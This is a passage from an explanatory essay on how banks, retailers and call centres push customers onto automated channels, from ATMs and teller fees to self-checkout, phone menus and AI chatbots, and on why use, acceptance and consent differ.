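# How firms push users onto AI systems and what that does to consent

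## What does it mean to push users onto an automated system?

A self-service technology is a machine or program that lets customers do what an employee used to do. Examples include cash machines, self-checkouts, phone menus and, more recently, chatbots. Some customers use these technologies because they suit them, while others use them because the firm has closed the older channel or made it more expensive, slower or harder to find. A push policy is any measure, including compulsion, that a firm uses to move customers to a channel they did not ask for. Firms have used push policies for decades and now apply them to AI chatbots, AI features in ordinary software, and AI agents, which carry out tasks with several steps, such as browsing, booking or buying, under limited supervision.

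Customers who wanted help from Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, used to walk into a branch and speak to a teller, but those who message the bank today reach software first. *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026) describes a platform that handles more than two million conversations a month by voice and message. It routes each one to a chatbot, to a fixed procedure for regulated matters such as fraud disputes, or to a human specialist if the customer's words suggest distress. According to the bank, about 84.6% of self-service messaging interactions in May 2026 were resolved without leaving the messaging channel.

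That number is close to what call-centre managers call containment, the share of customer contacts that end in the automated system without reaching an employee. Managers like high containment because it is cheap. But the figure can include customers who gave up as well as those who got an answer. Tarre's account does not include the bank's test for "resolved".

### Four kinds of pressure

Firms can push customers onto an automated system through price steering, which means making the automated channel cheaper or the old one more expensive, by a fee, a discount or a bundle. Customers can still use the old channel if they pay more. In December 2024, Commonwealth Bank announced a A$3 "assisted withdrawal fee" for taking out cash at a branch, at a post office or by phone, while withdrawals from its own cash machines stayed free. The plan met immediate political opposition. *What's fair in the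 fight to keep bank branches* (Smales, 2024) explains that the bank then paused the change for six months for the 10% of affected customers who it said would be worse off. Bloomberg's *Biggest Australian Bank Nixes Plan to Charge for Cash Withdrawals* (2024) overstated this retreat, reporting that the bank had scrapped the fee within a day.

The fee came with a default, which is the option that applies if the user does nothing. FST's *CBA backflips on cash withdrawal fee for now* reports that the bank would automatically move holders of an old account, Complete Access, to a newer one, Smart Access, whose terms already included the fee. A customer who ignored the letter would have started paying to use a teller without making any decision.

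Software firms use defaults in the same way and combine them with interface design. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how apps present AI features, found that the exercise-tracking app Strava added AI comments to users' activities with no option to turn them off. Snapchat lists its AI assistant among a user's contacts even if the user never writes to it. Some of these designs are deceptive patterns, also called dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users against their own aims. A default is not deceptive in itself, because some option has to apply when a user does nothing, and a firm may honestly choose the one that most users would pick. The default becomes a problem when the firm chooses the option that suits itself and makes it awkward to undo.

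A firm can also remove the alternative by closing the old channel, so that customers must use the new one or leave. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank CBA introduces $3 fee when customers access cash* notes that Macquarie Bank, a smaller Australian rival, had ended its cash services altogether before Commonwealth Bank tried its fee. In Britain, *Bank branch closures*, by the consumer group Which?, counts 6,872 closures since January 2015, or 69% of the network. The pressure a closure puts on customers depends on the switching cost, which is the time, money or data they lose by moving to another provider. Switching also doesn't help a customer who wants a teller if every bank in town has closed its branch.

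A branch closure is not always a push, because some branches close after customers have already stopped visiting. Smales points out that rural decline, digital banking and falling cash use have all cut the number of people who walk into Australian branches. Often many customers leave a branch because they prefer the app, the cost per remaining visitor rises, the bank closes the branch, and the people who never wanted to leave have to go too. The statistics count both groups as digital customers, although only the first chose to switch. The second group is not small. The Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services*, which the UK government commissioned and published in November 2026, reports evidence that more than three million adults regularly rely on in-person banking. It also cites estimates that cutbacks have left about 40% of consumers without a local in-person service, and that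 nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed to do.

A subtler method is obstruction, in which the firm keeps the alternative but makes it slow, hidden or tiring to reach. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, collects complaints about this from bank customers and quotes several in *Chatbots in consumer finance*. One person had received a demand for a debt they did not owe. The phone line asked for account details and the online chat kept redirecting them to log in, but they had no account. The CFPB calls this a "doom loop", a cycle of unhelpful automated replies with no way to reach an employee. Such a customer lacks a human fallback, a person they can reach when the automated channel fails or when they refuse to use it.

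Complaints can't show how common the problem is, because they come only from people who have something to complain about. For a rough sense of scale, HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026) cites a survey by the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, in which 26% of consumers found it difficult or impossible to reach the right person to resolve a query. The question covered every channel, including branches, so chatbots account for only some of that 26%.

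Customers cannot see obstruction in advance the way they can see a fee. A person choosing between two bank accounts can compare their fees but has no easy way to learn how long it takes to reach a human at each bank until something goes wrong. The CFPB makes this point and adds that this lack of visibility hurts competitors who spend money on good support, because new customers cannot tell them apart from the rest.

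Staffing cuts can also become obstruction, because a phone line with fewer staff has a longer queue. Commonwealth Bank came close to doing this in July 2025, when it announced that an AI "voice bot" would replace 45 customer service jobs. It reversed the decision after weeks of pressure from staff and their union, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank said that its first assessment had not considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles had never been redundant, according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*.

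### Using, accepting and consenting

A bank can count how many customers used its chatbot last month, but it is much less clear what the count means, because people tend to use the same label for three different things.

Use, acceptance and consent can each occur without the others. Use is behaviour, such as typing into a chat box. Acceptance is a favourable attitude to a system. Consent is a voluntary and informed permission that changes what another party may rightly do. The person with the disputed debt used the chat but plainly did not accept it. Another customer may think chatbots are a good idea and never need one. A third may enjoy talking to the bank's chatbot without ever having agreed that the bank may train new software on the conversation. The third case matters in practice because Capital One, a large US bank, built its chatbot technology by training on real customer conversations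 and chat logs, according to the CFPB.

Economists use revealed preference to infer what people prefer from what they choose among the options they had, so the inference depends on what those options were. If a bank offers a teller and a chatbot on equal terms, a customer's choice of the chatbot is evidence that they prefer it to the teller. If the bank has closed the branch, the same choice shows only that they preferred the chatbot to having no service or changing banks.

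The usual models of technology adoption at work explain people's intention to use a new system by how useful and easy to use they find it. Researchers built these models mostly in settings where adoption was voluntary. Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, tested them in a banking field study where use was mandatory and found that the relationships between the factors were different.

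Consent has the most exact meaning of the three, thanks largely to medical ethics. Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, explain the basic idea: a person who consents exercises a right, and so permits someone else to do what would otherwise be wrong. A doctor who freezes a mole off a patient's neck without asking violates the patient's right over their own body. The same act with permission violates nothing. Bioethicists usually require that the person be capable of deciding, and then set four further conditions:

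- Information: whoever asks for permission must disclose the relevant facts about what they mean to do.
- Understanding: the person must grasp enough of those facts to know what they are agreeing to.
- Voluntariness: the decision must be the person's own, free of coercion and similar control.
- An act of permission: the person must do something that signals agreement.

Philosophers disagree about how strict these conditions are. Bromwich and Millum imagine Dawn, who gets bored two minutes into the consent form for a low-risk asthma study and joins anyway. On the common view, her consent is invalid because she did not understand what the researchers told her. Bromwich and Millum think it may be valid because she had a fair opportunity to understand and passed it up. They contrast her with 22 chronically ill patients in Brooklyn in 1963, who had no such opportunity because researchers injected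 them with live cancer cells without telling them what the injection contained. This distinction is useful for software, where hardly anyone reads the terms. On this account, a user who skips a clear notice may still give valid consent, but a firm that hides the important part cannot rely on the user's click as consent.

Permission also has a limited scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as permission for a particular party to do a particular thing under a certain description. A customer who agrees to let a chatbot look up a balance has not, by doing so, agreed to let it move the money.

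Many push policies therefore do not require consent. In most places, a bank is free to close a branch without each customer's permission, even if the closure is harsh or a bad policy. A firm needs consent when it wants to do something it otherwise may not do, such as process personal data, record a voice or let an agent spend from an account. Pressure can then invalidate that consent, as European data protection law makes explicit. Guidelines from 2020 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020), treat consent as invalid if the person has no real choice, feels compelled, or will suffer for refusing. In a later opinion on services that offer users a choice between paying and accepting tracking, the EDPB (2024) added that a fee must not be so high that it effectively prevents a free choice. This limits price steering, but only for consent to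 the use of personal data.

Outside that body of law, there is much less agreement on how much pressure is too much, and theories of voluntariness differ on whether a fee or a closed branch can count as coercion. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems with humanlike manners, takes the demanding position that if circumstances have already narrowed a person's options, the appearance of consent is no evidence that the decision was the person's own. Its examples include domestic violence and severe deprivation, which are far more serious than an A$3 fee.

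### Why firms push, and what customers get

The most obvious motive for pushing users onto automated systems is to save money. The CFPB cites reports that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per customer interaction compared with a human agent, or $8 billion a year in total. Rohit Chopra, its director in 2023, said in a CFPB release that many financial institutions were using AI "to steer people toward chatbots" to reduce costs. Providing physical cash is expensive too. The Nightly reports that Commonwealth Bank spent A$410 million on cash services in the year to June 2024, including A$310 million on keeping cash on hand.

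Automation saves firms money partly by moving work to customers. When a bank replaces an employee who explains its refund policy with a chatbot that links to the policy page, customers have to find the relevant paragraph themselves. The bank paid for the employee's time, but the customers' time doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

Money already spent on a system also encourages firms to push users onto it. Commonwealth Bank moved nearly 700 chatbot topics onto its new platform, and engineers from several Microsoft product groups worked with the bank's staff in Sydney to build it. Once such a system is built, each extra conversation costs little, and the managers who approved the project need to show that people use it.

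Firms also tell investors how much their systems are used. In August 2026, in the week of its interim results, the South African bank Absa said that its chatbot handled over 100,000 queries a month from about 1.6 million users, according to ITWeb's *Absa’s AI chatbot reaches 1.6m users* (2026). That is roughly one query per user every sixteen months, but the headline gives only the number of users.

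The remaining motive is data. Conversations with customers provide training material and help a bank decide what to sell to whom. The CFPB warns that banks may invest in features that promote products and neglect those that solve problems. It adds that automated systems may be less likely than employees to waive a fee.

Customers also benefit from automated systems, which can answer at any hour. PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog* acknowledges that chatbots may save people minutes or hours on hold for a routine question. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, reported in *AI banking chatbots from frustration to delight*, 78% of people who preferred chatbots to human representatives gave quick responses as a reason, and 69% gave the handling of simple queries. But the benefit depends on the task. In Deloitte's 2021 research, 82% of people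 who had used a chatbot to ask about a product said they would not do so again. Automated systems can also offer privacy, since asking a machine about an overdraft may be easier than asking a teller who lives on the same street.

Lower prices are possible but less certain. The Independent Review's chair, Richard Lloyd, observes that bank customers ultimately pay for physical branches, so a cheaper channel could make banking cheaper for everyone. Whether a bank passes on the saving depends on competition, and Smales notes that four banks control more than 75% of mortgages and deposits in Australia.

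### From the grocery shelf to the AI agent

Self-service dates back at least to 1916, when Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly grocery in Memphis, where shoppers took goods from the shelves instead of handing a list to a clerk. Barclays installed a cash machine in north London in 1967. Phone menus spread through call centres from the 1980s, and supermarkets adopted self-checkout in the following decades. Capital One launched its text-message chatbot, Eno, in 2017, and Bank of America announced its own, Erica, in 2018. In late 2024 Commonwealth Bank introduced a generative AI chatbot, which composes its replies instead of picking them from a list. By August 2026 Absa was calling its chatbot "agentic".

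People who expect customers to come to accept AI usually cite this history. They argue that customers complained about earlier machines and now use them without a thought. This argument depends on two claims that need separate tests. The first is that using a system, even under pressure, shows something about acceptance. The second is that cash machines and self-checkouts are a guide to what will happen with AI, even though a cash machine does one fixed job, while a chatbot can give a wrong answer and an agent can spend the customer's money.

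## How were cash machines, self-checkout and other self-service made normal?

Cash machines are the best example for the view that customers adopt self-service willingly. In the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Banking Flap Over Higher Fees on ATMs*, cash-machine transactions quadrupled after 1983 while the number of bank tellers fell by less than 10%, so most customers who used a machine in those years could still have gone to a teller. The machines worked around the clock, and customers used them more than the banks had expected. Many people replaced one visit to a teller with two or three smaller withdrawals from a machine, so the banks saved less than they had hoped.

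Citibank eventually tried to get customers to use its cash machines less often. American Banker's *Citi, Combating Too-Frequent ATM Visits, Hikes Minimum Withdrawal* reports that the bank raised its minimum withdrawal to twice what rival New York banks required, although its own account holders could still take out as little as $20 through another screen. It is hard to argue that customers used the machines only under pressure when the bank was trying to reduce that use.

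Norwegians used cash machines even when they had to pay a fee. *Transaction Pricing and the Adoption of Electronic Payments* (Bolt, Humphrey and Uittenbogaard, 2008) explains that Norwegian banks let customers use their own bank's machines for free during business hours, but charged for withdrawals in the evening or at another bank's machine. The average fee per withdrawal, counting the free ones, rose from €0.05 in 1990 to €0.29 in 1999, while withdrawals rose from 14 to 24 per person per year. The figures do not separate evening withdrawals from daytime ones, but at least some customers evidently thought evening withdrawals were worth a fee.

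Cash machines let customers withdraw money when the branch was closed, which they could not do before. Their popularity shows that customers wanted this, but not that they would have been happy to lose the teller.

### Reserving tellers for larger accounts

Citibank began its machine banking programme in 1977. Time's *The Savings Revolution* puts the bank's investment in new consumer technology at $225 million and its machines on the streets of New York at 468. The bank then told customers with less than $5,000 in their accounts that they had to use the machines instead of the tellers, as The Christian Science Monitor's *A tale of two banks* (1983) describes.

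The rule did not last. Siegel wrote in *The Computer That Calls Itself A Bank* (March 1984) that installation and use of the machines had gone fairly smoothly until the bank tried to limit access to tellers, and that it backed off after heavy criticism. John Heilshorn, a Citicorp executive, played the episode down as a public relations miscalculation. Siegel does not say how many small-balance customers changed their habits while the rule was in force, but after the bank dropped it, the machines were still handling more than 70 million transactions a year. Limiting access to tellers probably explains very little of Citibank's success with cash machines.

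Citibank's rule was unusually easy to attack because tellers were still serving richer customers in the same branch. A branch closure treats everyone in the area alike and is much harder to reverse. That may be why Citibank had to abandon its rule, while British banks could close thousands of branches over the past decade.

Some banks used fees to much the same effect. According to *Time*, Morgan Guaranty, another New York bank, introduced a $60 monthly fee on checking accounts with balances below $5,000, which drove away most customers who were not well off.

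### The three-dollar teller fee

The First National Bank of Chicago tried a more precise form of price steering in April 1995, when it announced a $3 fee for some teller transactions. According to American Banker's *Banking's entitlement program*, the bank reasoned that a $100 deposit cost more to process through a teller than through a machine, and that customers with low balances did not bring in enough money to cover the difference. Robin Foote, a senior vice president, said customers with high balances were subsidising the rest.

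The fee applied mainly to a new Self-Service Account, which had no minimum balance and no monthly charge. Customers paid $3 whenever they asked a teller to do something that a machine or the automated phone line could have done for free. Talk-show hosts joked about the fee, and Maxine Waters, a member of Congress from California, called for a boycott. Some competitors gave customers $3 for using a teller, according to the Associated Press's *Bank One eliminates teller fees*.

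The bank soon softened its terms. American Banker's *1st National of Chicago Backs Away From Controversial Teller-Use Fees* reports that the bank halved the savings balance required for unlimited free teller visits, from $5,000 to $2,500, and raised the number of free visits for other customers from two to four a month. A year after the announcement, it cut the fee from $3 to $1.50 on most of the accounts that had it and kept the full fee only on the Self-Service Account.

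Bank officials said the teller fee had worked. Customers now made 80% of their transactions by phone or cash machine, up from 75% a year earlier, according to American Banker's *First Chicago NBD to Cut Its Controversial Teller Fee on Most Accounts*. Three-quarters of transactions had therefore already moved before the fee existed. Unless phone and cash-machine use would otherwise have fallen, the fee accounts for at most five percentage points, and perhaps less, because cash-machine use was growing across the country. Customers of the bank's merger partner in Michigan and Indiana never paid the fee and could have served as a comparison group, but American Banker gives no figures for them.

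The effect on deposits looks much larger, as the number made at the bank's machines more than doubled. But First Chicago dropped an existing fee for machine deposits at the same time as it introduced the teller fee, so customers may have switched to avoid the new charge or because the old one had ended.

In American Banker's *Customers Vindicate First Chicago on Teller Fees*, William Isaac, a former chairman of the US agency that insures bank deposits, wrote that 91.5% of the bank's customers had an account with the teller-fee option by June 1996 and that they had "voted with their wallets". The account was an improvement for some of them. Before 1995, customers who couldn't keep a minimum balance had to pay a monthly charge, but now they could bank for free if they avoided the tellers. New accounts in low- and moderate-income areas of Chicago rose by 57%.

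Yet customers could not get the free account without the teller fee, so choosing that account does not show what they thought of the fee. Many probably planned never to pay it.

Within a month of First Chicago's announcement, Citicorp took the opposite approach, dropping most of its electronic banking fees and keeping teller service free. Both banks made machines cheaper relative to tellers, but only First Chicago was mocked nationally. Foote conceded that Citicorp's move was "fabulous public relations".

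Accounts differ on how much the fee hurt First Chicago. In a survey by the Bank Administration Institute, an industry body, more than 80% of bank customers said they would leave if their bank introduced teller fees. First Chicago said its losses were minimal, which suggests that people threaten to leave a bank much more readily than they leave. But Bank One, which took over First Chicago, abolished the $3 fee in December 2002 to help win back unhappy customers. American Banker's *Bank One's Two-Pronged Image Makeover* reports that the bank also planned 30 new branches and 70 more cash machines in the Chicago area after years of flat market share. The fee was probably only one reason its share had stalled.

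### Paper and electronic payments in Norway

First Chicago acted alone, so its customers could go to a competitor that did not charge. Norwegian banks spent more than a decade trying to avoid that problem. *A retrospective on the introduction of prices in the Norwegian payment system* (Enge and Øwre, 2006) traces the dispute over charges to the 1960s, when employers began paying wages into bank accounts instead of in cash. Workers used cheques to get at their money. Unions and employers recorded in a 1974 agreement that they had accepted the new system on the assumption that the cheques would be free.

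Cheques were expensive to process, and every bank would have gained if all of them had charged for them. But the first bank to charge would have lost customers to the others. Enge and Øwre describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. The banks therefore tried to act together. A government price freeze blocked their first plan in 1978. In January 1985 the commercial banks agreed to give customers four free cheques a month and charge at least 3 kroner for each additional one, but in March a government ministry refused to exempt the plan from competition rules.

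The largest banks then introduced charges individually anyway. Bolt and colleagues say the banks coordinated the timing, but Enge and Øwre, who had access to the banking associations' correspondence, say the big banks went ahead separately and the smaller ones followed.

Very few people protested by this stage, and Enge and Øwre do not believe that any bank lost many customers. They suggest that the public had lost interest after years of arguing about the fees, and that changing banks took too much time and effort to be worth doing to avoid a few kroner. If the second explanation is right, the calm reaction is poor evidence of acceptance.

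The banks then widened the price gap between paper and electronic payments. Commercial and savings banks charged an average of 5.59 kroner for a cheque in 1990, and by 2006 the average across all banks was 27.34 kroner. The price of a card payment rose only from 1.74 to 2.37 kroner. Norwegians wrote 101 million cheques in 1984, the peak year, and had almost stopped by 2006.

Humphrey, Kim and Vale (2001), in *Realizing the gains from electronic payments*, concluded from Norwegian data that people were "quite sensitive" to the relative prices of cash withdrawals, cheques and debit cards. This suggests that fees changed how people paid, but a study of one country can't easily show what would have happened without them. Card payments were also becoming more convenient in these years as more shops accepted them.

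Bolt and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the earlier study, used the Netherlands as a comparison. Dutch banks did not charge customers for individual payments. Their customers moved to electronic payments anyway:

| Payments per person per year | Norway, 1990 | Norway, 2004 | Netherlands, 1990 | Netherlands, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | 5 | 146 | 1 | 77 |
| Electronic bank transfer | 15 | 78 | 44 | 124 |
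| Paper bank transfer | 53 | 18 | 34 | 18 |
| Cheque | 12 | less than 1 | 17 | 0 |

The Dutch stopped writing cheques without any fee to discourage them. To estimate how much Norway's fees had added, Bolt and colleagues modelled the differences between the two countries. In their model, card use depends mainly on the number of card terminals in shops and the price of a card payment compared with a cash withdrawal. They estimated that a 1% change in the number of terminals goes with a 0.53% change in card use, and a 1% change in the relative price with a 0.22% change.

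In Norway, the number of terminals per person grew by about 15% a year, and the relative price of card payments fell by about 11% a year. The predicted annual growth of card use relative to cash withdrawals is therefore:

(15% × 0.53) + (11% × 0.22) ≈ 8.0% + 2.4% = 10.4%

Pricing accounts for 2.4 of the 10.4 percentage points of growth (23%), and terminals account for the rest. Bolt and colleagues say that pricing accelerated the shift by about 20%, but the acceleration is 30% when compared with the 8 percentage points of growth that the model predicts without fees. By either measure, most of the movement to cards did not depend on the fees.

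The estimate is fragile because it rests on fifteen years of data from two countries, and the effect of price on card use almost disappears in one alternative version of the model. The number of terminals is also a proxy for everything else that made cards attractive, including convenience and security. The model doesn't separately measure the removal of paper services, so it can't show how many people switched because of it.

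Price had more effect on how people paid bills. The fee for a paper transfer rose from €0.35 to €2.76, while an electronic one never cost more than about €0.31. Bolt and colleagues estimate that the widening gap added about 3.7 percentage points a year to the growth of electronic transfers. They suggest price had less effect on card use because people already valued the convenience, and because a card payment cost more than the average cash withdrawal until after 1996.

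Enge and Øwre also give the fees only part of the credit. In the 1980s Norwegian banks had several incompatible card systems, and customers could use their cards only in some shops. The banks merged these systems into a shared network, BankAxept, during the 1990s. Norges Bank, the country's central bank, considers this coordination the deciding factor in Norwegians' heavy use of cards.

### A discount for pumping petrol

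Petrol stations charged customers less if they filled the tank themselves. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, trace the idea to a Los Angeles station in 1947. Only about 1% of American stations offered self-service in 1969, but the share rose to 8.2% in 1972, 38.3% in 1977, 58.7% in 1982 and 79.9% in 1992.

Basker and colleagues estimate that self-service petrol cost about 7% less than full service in 1982. Oil shocks in 1974 and 1979 had made drivers more interested in small savings. Full service was also becoming less useful, because attendants used to check the oil and water at each visit, but newer engines needed less attention and by the 1980s many had a warning light.

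Around 30% of the stations in Basker and colleagues' sample offered both kinds of pump. Based on the average sales they report, customers at these stations bought about 64% of their petrol at the self-service pumps and about 36% from attendants between 1977 and 1992. This is better evidence of preference than the growth in self-service stations, because these drivers could choose either option in the same place. Most would do the work for a discount, and a large minority would pay more to avoid it. The sales figures don't show how many of the 64% would have served themselves if both pumps had charged the same price.

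The price difference between full service and self-service was larger than the saving on wages. Basker and colleagues calculate that a self-service station needed about a quarter fewer attendants. Converting one pump from full service to self-service saved about $1,680 a year in wages but cost the station between $5,740 and $10,740 in lost revenue. The true saving was probably somewhat higher, because the wage figure leaves out the time attendants spent waiting for cars. Basker and colleagues think some stations were practising price discrimination, charging more to customers who care less about price. Shepard (1989), in *Price Discrimination and Retail Configuration*, had already found evidence of this in data on individual stations.

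If this explanation is right, the lower self-service price was only partly a reward for the customer's labour, and stations were also charging a premium to people who wanted help or struggled without it.

Over time, drivers had less choice between full service and self-service. Basker and colleagues write that full-service stations had virtually disappeared by 1992, although their figures show that a fifth of stations still offered no self-service, including some in New Jersey and Oregon, which banned it. In places with a ban, less than 5% of pumps were self-service, compared with about 70% elsewhere. Drivers in New Jersey presumably liked being served about as much as drivers in Pennsylvania did. They used attendants because the law banned self-service, just as drivers in other states increasingly served themselves because the attendants had gone.

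Airlines used both rewards and penalties to move passengers away from airport desks. Ryanair, an Irish low-cost airline, charges passengers who check in at the airport instead of online. Shep Hyken, a commentator in RetailWire's *How should self-checkout be incentivized?* (2017), recalls that airlines gave passengers cash discounts and extra frequent-flier miles for booking and checking in online, and that the change still took years. Online check-in also saves time at the airport, so the share of passengers who use it is not enough to determine how much the fee contributed.

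### Directing shoppers to self-checkout

Supermarkets have moved shoppers to self-checkout mainly through store design and the number of staffed tills they open. They rarely charge extra for a cashier.

Self-checkout dates from the 1980s, and in 1986 a Florida company called CheckRobot installed an early version in a Kroger supermarket near Atlanta. Adoption was slower than some retailers expected. Ralph Jacobson, another RetailWire commentator, remembered a national supermarket chain announcing in the early 2000s that half the checkouts in its new stores would be self-service, which never happened. Retailers installed the machines much more aggressively in the decade before 2024.

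The usual measure of self-service machines' success is the number of people who have used one. According to ConnectPOS, a checkout software company cited in Kim, Kwon and colleagues' *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, 47% of American consumers regularly used self-checkout in December 2019 and another 31% had used it at least once. These figures count people rather than purchases, so a shopper who scans a carton of milk every Tuesday but takes the big weekly shop to a cashier is a regular user. They also don't distinguish shoppers who walked past an idle cashier to reach the machine from those who found every staffed till closed.

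Kim and colleagues offer better evidence, from a South Korean chain of office-supplies shops. They studied 20 stores between January 2021 and May 2023, three of which added self-checkout machines at different times. They compared changes in those three stores with changes in the other 17 to remove trends common to all of them. The number of transactions at staffed tills fell by about 15% compared with the other stores. The average purchase at those tills grew by about 7%, which suggests that the people who moved to the machines had small baskets.

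The stores still had cashiers, so this 15% is a rough estimate of the share of purchases that move to machines when staffed tills remain. Three stores are a small sample, and shoppers buying printer paper may not behave like families buying groceries. Kim and colleagues also estimate that the number of cashiers fell by about 4%, although elsewhere in the paper they describe staffing as stable. Fewer cashiers can mean longer queues, which may have pushed some shoppers to the machines.

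Queues are the hardest form of pressure to identify. Shoppers sensibly choose the shorter line, but the store controls how long the cashier line is by deciding how many cashiers to schedule. Several commentators in RetailWire's discussion said that speed was the only incentive self-checkout needed. One described a Home Depot where shoppers waited for the machines while cashiers stood idle, which is good evidence that shoppers there preferred self-checkout. Choosing the machines would be much weaker evidence of preference in a store with one cashier and a queue of eight people.

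Store layout and staff can also steer shoppers toward self-service. RetailWire describes a CVS pharmacy in Manhattan with four self-checkout machines along the front of the store and two employees beside them who greeted shoppers and helped with problems. The two staffed registers stood to one side, and usually only one was in use. The help was probably welcome, but shoppers who wanted to pay a cashier had to look for one.

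Asda, a British supermarket then owned by Walmart, went further and removed the option of a cashier for some small purchases. In 2017 RetailWire reported that customers had to use self-service, at least in some situations, if their shopping came to less than £100. The rule became public after a woman complained that the store had made her scan 60 items worth more than £120, even though that was over the limit.

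None of these sources separates shoppers who switched to self-checkout because a store closed its staffed tills from those who switched because the machines were quicker. The Korean study comes closest to measuring willing use, but the sources include no comparable estimate for stores that removed their cashiers.

### The partial retreat

By early 2024 several retailers were reducing their use of self-checkout. CNN's *Customers have soured on self-checkout, and a new study says there's proof* (2024) lists the changes and, for some of them, the reasons:

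| Retailer | Change | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Booths, a British supermarket chain | Removing machines from all but two of its 28 stores | None given |
| Dollar General | Moving employees to the front of its stores to serve customers at tills | It had started to rely "too much" on self-checkout |
| Five Below, a discount retailer | More staffed tills in new stores | Higher losses of merchandise in stores with more self-checkout |
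| ShopRite | Removed machines from a store in Delaware | Customer complaints |
| Costco | More staff in self-checkout areas | Non-members were using other people's membership cards |
| Target | Limited self-checkout to ten items in a handful of stores | None given |
| Walmart | Removed machines from some stores in New Mexico | None given |

CNN's headline attributes the retreat from self-checkout to customers, but only ShopRite's decision clearly fits that. Five Below was worried about losses, and Costco was worried about people evading its membership fee. Dollar General's statement could refer to theft, poor service or both.

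Companies with self-checkout lanes and apps lost about 4% of their merchandise, more than double the industry average, according to a study of retailers in the United States, Britain and other European countries cited by CNN. The losses include honest mistakes as well as theft. Retailers that adopted self-checkout may also differ from others in ways that affect losses, so the machines may not explain the whole gap.

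These losses have little to do with whether customers like self-checkout. Some shoppers may like it because it makes stealing easy. A store can therefore remove machines that most of its customers prefer.

There is separate evidence that shoppers value cashiers. Researchers at Drexel University ran five studies comparing staffed checkout with self-checkout for a basket of 15 items. Participants felt more loyal to the store and more likely to return after using a staffed till. The researchers attributed this to the effort the cashier saved them and their sense that a store ought to provide this service. They also suggested that shoppers might accept the extra work of self-checkout if the store rewarded them, as petrol stations once did.

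The size of the basket probably affected the result, since scanning and bagging fifteen items feels like work. The shoppers who moved to machines in Korea seem to have been buying only a few things, and RetailWire's commentators, who disagreed about much else, often said that self-checkout worked best for small purchases.

Target's ten-item limit is consistent with this, but it also took away a choice. Asda had sent people with small baskets to the machines, and Target sent people with large baskets to the cashiers. Asda's rule would raise self-checkout use and Target's would lower it, even if no shopper's opinion of the machines had changed.

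## How did phone menus and chatbots make it hard to reach a person?

People who phone a company can't see how many employees are working or which button leads to one, whereas shoppers at Asda could see the cashiers even when the store's rules sent them to a machine. A firm can therefore keep its staff and still make them very hard to reach. Phone menus let firms do this decades before chatbots did.

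### Inside an automated phone line

As banks grew, they moved much of the work of answering calls to interactive voice response, a system that speaks to callers and reacts to the keys they press or the words they say. The CFPB gives two reasons for the change: routing calls to the right employees and reducing costs. A typical call goes through these steps:

1. Menu: the system asks what the caller wants. If the caller answers aloud, speech-recognition software turns the words into text and matches them to a fixed list of requests, such as "balance" or "lost card".
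2. Identification: the system asks for an account number, a date of birth or a PIN and looks for a matching record.
3. Routing: a set of rules determines where the call goes next, depending on the request, the customer's record and how busy the staff are.
4. Self-service: the system tries to finish the job, for example by reading out a balance or taking a card payment. If the call ends here, managers count it as contained.
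5. Transfer: the system puts the remaining callers in a queue for an employee, who may or may not see what they have already typed in.

Any of these steps can save callers time or block them. Asking for an account number speeds things up for most customers, but one person in the CFPB's complaint files couldn't get through because they had no account and were disputing someone else's debt. Speech recognition spares people a long menu, and voice systems can reduce complaints. But call-centre research summarised in *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) found that complaints and requests for a human both rise when the software mishears callers.

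Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, distinguish a warm transfer, in which the first agent explains the problem to the next one before leaving, from a cold transfer, in which the customer has to start again. The customers they surveyed preferred warm transfers even if they had to wait longer. Cold transfers are more common, and are usually the only kind chatbots can offer.

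Containment is easy to measure because the system only has to record whether it transferred the call, not why the call ended. Suppose a customer phones about a refund, gets lost in the menu and hangs up. She tries twice more with the same result. On her fourth call she reaches an employee, who solves the problem in five minutes. Three of the four calls never reached an employee, so the containment rate is 75%. If the menu had offered her an employee at the start, there would have been one call and a containment rate of zero.

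A manager with a containment target looks better in the first case, even though the customer had a worse time and the employee did the same work. The easiest way to raise the containment rate is to move the option to speak to a person further down the menu, which doesn't solve any customer's problem.

Some firms also count repeat contacts, which reveals part of the problem. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, records whether customers come back about the same issue within seven days. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did so after 43% of chats in a sample from August 2024. This measure still misses people who give up for good.

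Callers found ways around the menus. In 2005 Paul English, an American software entrepreneur, published a list of companies' phone numbers with the keys to press to reach an employee. It grew into GetHuman, a website where people shared these shortcuts. People who looked up the shortcuts clearly wanted to reach an employee, though the directory doesn't show how many other callers were content with the menu. Companies would still have logged GetHuman's readers as users of the automated line.

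### Why hassle can be profitable

Some waiting is unavoidable because calls arrive at random and no firm can always have the right number of staff. Marketing researchers Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu accept this but argue that some firms would gain from making complaints tiresome even if an easier process cost nothing to run. Their plain-language account, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), describes research at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel.

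Most of the call centres had at least two levels of staff. At an Indian call centre that served a seller of language-learning products, first-level agents could send a replacement or check an order but not give refunds. They told callers who insisted on a refund to phone the US headquarters during business hours. Some callers never made the second call, so the company kept their money.

Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, built a mathematical model of this arrangement. Its main assumptions are:

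- Customers' complaints differ in severity, and some are false.
- First-level agents can offer only limited compensation.
- A customer who wants more has to take the complaint to a higher level, such as a manager.
- Going further imposes a hassle cost on the customer. Ryan, in *Is a 'hassle cost' justified in resolving customer service issues?*, quotes the definition of this cost as the annoyance or frustration that a person experiences "should she be inconvenienced".

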